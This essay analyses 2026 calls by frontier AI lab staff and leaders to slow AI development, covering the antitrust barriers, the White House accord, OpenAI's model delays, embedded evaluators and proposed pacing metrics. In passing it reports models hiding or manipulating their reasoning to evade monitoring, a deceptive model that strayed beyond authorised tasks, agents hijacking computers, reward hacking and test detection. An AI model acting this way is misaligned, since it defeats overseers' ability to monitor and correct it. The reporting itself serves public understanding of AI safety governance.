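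Signing the letter probably took little courage at OpenAI. Axios reported that Altman told reporters the next day that the company had helped shape the wording. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an official OpenAI statement agreeing that the world might one day need to pace AI. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, from several companies, withheld their names.

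### Why they signed

Seventy of the first signers added comments, and their reasons differed widely. Schulman wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate, and hoped companies would start designing them before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and all the companies could see that the others wanted to slow down too.

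Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards automated AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao wrote that more time would help, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The list made it common knowledge that many builders were worried, as Schulman wanted. It also made Gao's observation common knowledge, so every reader now knew that their rivals expected nobody to stop first. Hume's two farmers had that kind of common knowledge, and some of their corn rotted. Klingner's hope also requires each company to know what the others would do after one of them stopped, which they can't learn from a list of names.

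Some people who signed the statement were much more frightened than its wording suggested. Micah Carroll, who works on the dangers of misbehaving AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

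Others had doubts about slowing down at all. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the present pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google scientist, warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt to slow down would be better than a sudden one in a crisis. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean directing more of the industry's research towards safety rather than doing less research.

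Many people will sign a request that both Carroll and Sawyer can accept, but each signature is then little evidence of what the signer would support in practice. About 6 percent of the first signers commented, so the comments do not show which view was typical.

Sceptics suspected the signers of wanting rules that would protect their employers, or of exaggerating the power of their products. O'Callahan (2026), an engineer at Google, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed simply because he agreed with the statement. He believed that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, and suspected that some critics found it too disturbing to accept that the signers meant it.

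### A chief scientist who stayed and a researcher who left

OpenAI's chief scientist gave a stronger warning on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

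In the same essay he said OpenAI was directing its work towards automated AI research because he thought this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He did not think researchers should collectively speed up the field greatly. But he saw one strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, which was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI systems. Fortune (2026), citing figures OpenAI released with the essay, reported that the company's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Pachocki's position is like that of a company in the earlier game that would like a mutual pause but races because it expects its rival to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate inside OpenAI" over how fast to go.

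Jacob Coxon had similar fears and resigned from Anthropic within two days of Pachocki's essay. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. Axios found that his post had more than 115 million views by 9 September.

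Coxon's resignation was the event of 2026 closest to what Benson-Tilsen had in mind. Coxon understood the technology, and he gave up his own work on it before asking colleagues to reconsider theirs. His example supported both of the expectations in Bicchieri's account, though it came from only one person. In Granovetter's terms he had a threshold of 0, but a cascade also needs a colleague with a threshold of 1. Most people who read his post did not work at an AI company, so they could not follow him by resigning. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who had also signed the July statement, resigned from Google in October, but they did so over military contracts.

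### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which said that companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage but made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

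Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. He wrote that trying to make those early models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the people who signed the pause letter, but a developer could use the same argument to put off a slowdown in any year, since researchers can usually learn more from the next generation of models than from the current one.

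His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
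3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Anthropic planned to give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

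Evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but they could help with the problem Favaro and Clark had described in June, because rivals who trusted the evaluators would know whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement. Where a company would pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same, evaluators could provide that trust even if disapproval of racing grew no stronger.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that leaving AI unbuilt would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. He expected a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

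### The replies from rival companies

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Amodei had asked for waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, but Altman said a day later that he did not believe companies needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation. According to The Indian Express, he hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own, and that shared standards would follow. Companies could start sooner this way, but each would at first decide for itself what pacing required.

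Musk replied "Dario is right", without adding a reservation or a promise. International Business Times Australia notes that Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. Musk's conduct after signing the 2023 pause letter suggests that his agreement does not reliably predict what he will do. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This fits the preference he had stated in January for slowing down if rivals did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the most advanced AI.

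The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had therefore all publicly supported a slower pace. Only Amodei and Altman had promised anything in these exchanges, and they had promised to let outsiders watch.

### Scientists inside and outside the companies

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published a paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Hinton and Bengio as well as Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song of Meta, all writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress in months or less.

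The researchers reason that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI. But AI systems can run in many copies at once, so fully automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better ones, which would do still more research. Anthropic had reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. The researchers also say that shortages of computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns from research could prevent an explosion.

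According to the Greek news site InfoCom, they proposed that governments place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does and how fast progress is. Governments would also prepare ways to control an acceleration, such as limits on how fast capabilities may grow and the power to interrupt high-stakes experiments. These proposals are more specific than the tools requested in July, and they came from the scientists now running such research and two of the field's founders. They asked governments to control the automation of AI research rather than forbid it.

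On 13 October, a larger group of about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, made a narrower request. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, and that they thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

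They also blamed some of the recent incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If stronger test environments would have prevented those incidents, the incidents show carelessness as well as dangerous AI, and a company can respond to carelessness by hiring security engineers. A developer could do everything these scientists asked for and still build AGI on a sealed network.

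### Builders who disapprove of the race

Unlike the critics in "Proof by Intimidation", most of the people who called for a slower pace in 2026 asked only for more care and more time, and many of them went on building AGI. Their calls made it much harder for a capabilities researcher to claim that only people who don't understand AI are afraid of it. But the researcher can now justify staying by pointing out that the company's chief scientist shares the fear, knows more about the danger than almost anyone, and still works there. Signing a statement may even make it easier to stay, because it lets people oppose the race while still taking part in it.

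The same calls may be more useful for helping the companies coordinate than for shaming them. Axios described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind meant what they said, their situation is more hopeful, since each would rather slow down if the others did. Companies with that preference need good reason to believe one another, not a heavier social penalty, and their leaders' public statements are a start. But a company that intended to keep racing would make the same statement, because it would gain most if its rivals slowed down and it did not.

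### What moved the leaders

Anthropic was already worried about the growing automation of AI research before the accident, the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation. Favaro and Clark gave it as their reason in June, and Amodei listed it first in September. It could also explain why people at several companies became alarmed at about the same time, since all of them could see AI taking over more of their own work.

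The accident probably mattered more to Altman. He described it in personal terms, paused training, and was soon telling officials and journalists that AI development might have to slow down. Alarm also grew as more details emerged in August, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. That may help explain the shift from June, when Anthropic asked for the option of slowing down, to September, when Amodei wrote that companies must do it. But automation was advancing quickly over the same weeks, and Amodei named both reasons, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more to him.

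Amodei's essay appeared less than a week after Coxon resigned, but the resignation was probably not the main reason for it. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, Pachocki published his warning before Coxon left, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Anthropic is also unlikely to have worked out a plan for resident evaluators in a few days. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published, and he probably increased the audience. Alberto similarly says that others had prepared the public to receive the essay well.

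The July statement is poor evidence that staff forced their managers to act, since senior managers signed it and OpenAI helped to word it. Perhaps the managers signed because they already knew how many of their staff were worried. OpenAI's leaders had learned in November 2023 what employees can do when most of them threaten to leave, and managers can avoid another such threat by agreeing early.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to Anthropic's commercial interest in a slowdown. The company was winning the race and about to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A common speed limit tends to keep companies in their present order, so the leader gives up least by accepting one. This motive fits OpenAI less well, because on Karpf's account it was behind and would have been agreeing to stay behind. Altman also said on 12 September that selling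 shares to the public that year would be "ill-advised" because of concerns about safety. However, International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier to expect a sale in 2027 at the earliest, so the company may have given up very little by waiting.

Neither Pachocki nor Amodei cited disapproval from respected critics as his reason for changing course. Pachocki pointed to what he had seen in OpenAI's models, and Amodei's two stated reasons were both events inside the industry. The critics may still have influenced them. People seldom admit to giving way to pressure, and the critics had spent years describing the dangers that both men now recognised in their own laboratories.

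A leader can be sincerely frightened and also stand to gain, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the other. Karpf's suspicion would be easier to test if Anthropic fell behind its competitors. If it still asked for a common limit then, commercial interest would be a much weaker explanation of Amodei's essay.

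## Whether the 2026 agreement slowed anything

Amodei could slow Anthropic down on his own, but he wanted the American government's help to set joint limits with OpenAI and Google and did not get it. On 13 September, the day after his essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, rejected the idea of an antitrust waiver for the companies. Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the slowdown itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the White House also did not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

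On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the leading AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let outsiders verify it, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. But a request from state legislators doesn't protect companies from federal antitrust law.

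### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight has described how the act might apply to AI companies that agree to slow down.

A court would first ask whether there was an agreement. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, including the hope that others will follow. It takes a legal risk when it agrees with its competitors to do so, even if nobody signs a contract.

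The court would then decide what kind of agreement it was. Some kinds are illegal "per se", which means that the court doesn't ask whether they did harm or had a good purpose. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. A promise among rivals to train fewer or weaker models looks much like a promise to limit output, and Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court put in this class.

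If the agreement fell outside that class, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. That test is better for the companies, but preventing a catastrophe may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 a society of engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger.

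Finally, the companies could seek an exemption. Congress has given some protection to joint research, but Holland & Knight consider it only partial. Informal approval from officials would not be enough. Oil companies tried that defence in a 1940 price-fixing case, and the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could grant immunity.

Companies could fund safety research together with less legal risk if each set its own timetable, but that would not slow anybody down. They could also admit outside evaluators without making a deal with a competitor. A law that limited every developer would avoid the legal risk, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The risk therefore falls almost entirely on the second of Amodei's three steps, in which companies would agree on limits.

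### The consumers' lawsuit

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which the plaintiffs call SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had also confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety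 concerns.

To win, the plaintiffs must show that the executives made an agreement, rather than merely voicing similar opinions. To collect damages, they must also show that they lost something. The companies could reply that their models have kept improving quickly, but that would suggest that those who promised to slow down had not done so.

Even if the case fails, it makes a joint pause harder to arrange. In the two-company game, a company facing a moderate penalty for racing pauses only if it is confident that its rival will too. The simplest way to give a rival that confidence is to announce a commitment and wait for a matching one, which is roughly what the plaintiffs call a conspiracy. Lawyers will now advise executives to be vague, and a vague statement gives a rival little confidence to stop a training run.

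### Incumbents and China

Other critics accuse the companies of wanting rules that only they can afford. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the largest developers already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, while smaller competitors would have to pay to create them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also called the safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors. The FTC said on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain their models and what they disclose.

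Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had proposed that mandatory safety rules cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and exempt startups and small developers. This answers part of the charge, but a startup would still become subject to the rules as it caught up with OpenAI and became a serious competitor. Even if the critics are right about the motive, rules that protect the leading companies could also slow them. DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs still ended.

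Competition from China is a stronger argument against some slowdowns than others. Amodei ranked possible agreements between democracies and authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent, and argued that going "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

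In a second essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so American companies could probably delay a model by a few weeks without losing their lead. A pause of a year would be much riskier unless Chinese companies joined it.

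### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks that each company should have:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
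- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. AI Central notes that it has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method. The leaders of six rival companies publicly put their names to the same short list, which makes it a little easier to shame a company that ignores it. But none of the four layers limits the pace of development, so a company could comply fully while training models as fast as it liked.

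The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might later make sense. These meetings may matter more than the four layers. When OpenAI proposed a shared measure of progress in November, Altman connected it to this promise, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The president's signature gives the meetings political cover, but the 1940 oil case suggests that it would not protect the companies in court.

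### What delayed OpenAI's models

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models several times in 2026.

| What OpenAI delayed | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra could be dangerous | Two weeks |
| Parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra | Possibly "critical" hacking ability | Less than four weeks from the announcement to release |
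| Its largest planned training run | More evidence of alignment needed | Reportedly still on hold in mid-September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives most of the details. After the incident, OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research computers, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure. It now monitors far more of its training, and estimates that this uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This extra computing continues after the pause has ended.

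The Astra delay began on 7 August, when OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety policy required stronger protection before work on such a model could continue. Tests later confirmed the ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and the company released the model on 3 September with extra safeguards. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

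OpenAI had first published that policy in December 2023, after a year of prominent warnings. If the warnings helped produce the policy, they also helped produce the delay nearly three years later. The September agreement can't have caused the delay, which happened before Amodei had written his essay.

Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came after Altman had agreed to pace the frontier. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

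But OpenAI had announced in August, before the agreement, that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Altman's promise may still have made it harder to relax that standard for a model that was nearly ready. Either way, the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, less than seven weeks after the earliest October date on which OpenAI could have released its predecessor.

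If an agreement were slowing AI, a company would hold back a model that had passed the company's tests because its rivals were holding back too. No leading developer had announced such a delay by early December 2026. A failed test delays one model at one company, and would do so even if the company had no rivals. That delay ends when the company fixes the fault or lowers its standard.

The two kinds of delay could merge if all the companies adopted the same test. A model that failed would then be delayed whichever company built it, and no company would fall behind the others by being strict. In autumn 2026, each company was still setting and grading its own tests.

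### Whether the evaluators got in

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

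METR is a more independent choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received the promised access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, except for limited categories such as customer data and some details of how models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also disclose what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. At the time, METR was the only evaluator with this much access.

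On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives each what a particular assessment requires. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. The promise did change conduct at both companies, since outsiders now see things they would not have seen in August. None of these agreements lets an evaluator stop a training run.

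### Faster progress after the call to slow down

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about a week. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen by about two and a half points between early September and 9 November, but it rose by five.

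Two models are too few to prove that progress sped up. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain by several points. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, for instance, with a range of about 152 to 158. The earlier trend was also already fast. Epoch had found that the best score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Still, nothing in the index suggests that the leading companies had slowed down.

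METR found stronger evidence of acceleration inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

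The result depends partly on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

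One of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay or later. Anthropic has since disclosed a newer one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models, dated August, September and November, and reports that the last is well above Fable 5.2. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so the models released in November are weak evidence about decisions made in September. The November internal model is better evidence, because Anthropic had at least some weeks to hold back.

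Amodei could reply that he called for a joint slowdown, not for Anthropic to stop alone. He could also say that Anthropic has slowed relative to what it might have done. That second claim is hard to check, and "slower" means little without a starting point. A company improving its models at 1.9 times its old rate could cut its speed by 30 percent and still be moving about a third faster than at its old rate.

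Spending plans give no sign of a long slowdown either. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. By Fortune's figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion the year before. Companies signed many of these contracts before September, and they need data centres to serve customers. But managers who expected to hold back their best models for years would have less reason to commit so much.

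### How to measure a slowdown

Companies can't keep to a limit on the pace of AI development without an agreed way to measure that pace. Computing power is the measure most often proposed. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared, fell below President Biden's old reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A limit at that level would not have applied to them.

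OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. The model reads a text it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is

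*L* = −(1/*n*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own computer code, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, which corresponds to about 40 percent. A model with a loss of 0.76, or about 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Small improvements in prediction can therefore bring large new abilities, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

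Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50 percent. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. His proposal is much more specific than the July statement, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes that he did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, which arises because each company tests its models on different texts.

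In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models and explaining why a limit on loss would not be enough. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Figures from his article for four OpenAI models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrate this.

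| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around any single number. If they could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining have lately behaved somewhat better, though they are also better at detecting tests.

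Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmark scores after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. He also suggests that a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. That delay would directly restrict automated AI research, and an evaluator inside the company could check whether the company was complying.

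Anthropic had already published some of the records he has in mind. They include the share of research led by AI and the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports was 6 percent in one week of July. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pace, so they can serve as a baseline.

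Every such measure also reveals something to rivals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by arguing that the details would be "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable concern, but a rival that can't see the evidence has less reason to trust Anthropic's restraint. Once a limit exists, evaluators could ease this problem by examining the secret data and publishing only whether a company had stayed within it.

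### What the following months would have to show

If the agreement is going to slow anything, the companies should name a first limit and a date within months. At least two of them should then hold back models that passed their own safety tests, and evaluators should confirm that none of these companies is secretly training a stronger one. The share of Anthropic's computing power that goes to safety should rise well above 6 percent, and the share of its research led by AI should stop climbing. The capability indices should rise more slowly, for unreleased models as well as public ones. The limit should also stay in place after a company that ignored it first releases a strong model.

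If the agreement was mainly talk, the companies will go on meeting and publishing data while releases continue every month or two. Individual models will miss their release dates after failing a test and come out some weeks later. The companies may even adopt a limit that slows no one, if they set it beyond anything they plan to train soon. For example, if their next models would reach a loss of only 0.72, an agreement not to go below 0.68 would not delay those models.

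A fall in the indices would not by itself show that the agreement had slowed progress, since researchers might have run out of easy improvements or a company might have run short of chips. The timing would help to distinguish these causes. An agreed limit should stop companies at about the same level of ability, and their progress should resume soon after they reach the safety milestone. A shortage of ideas would probably affect companies at different times.
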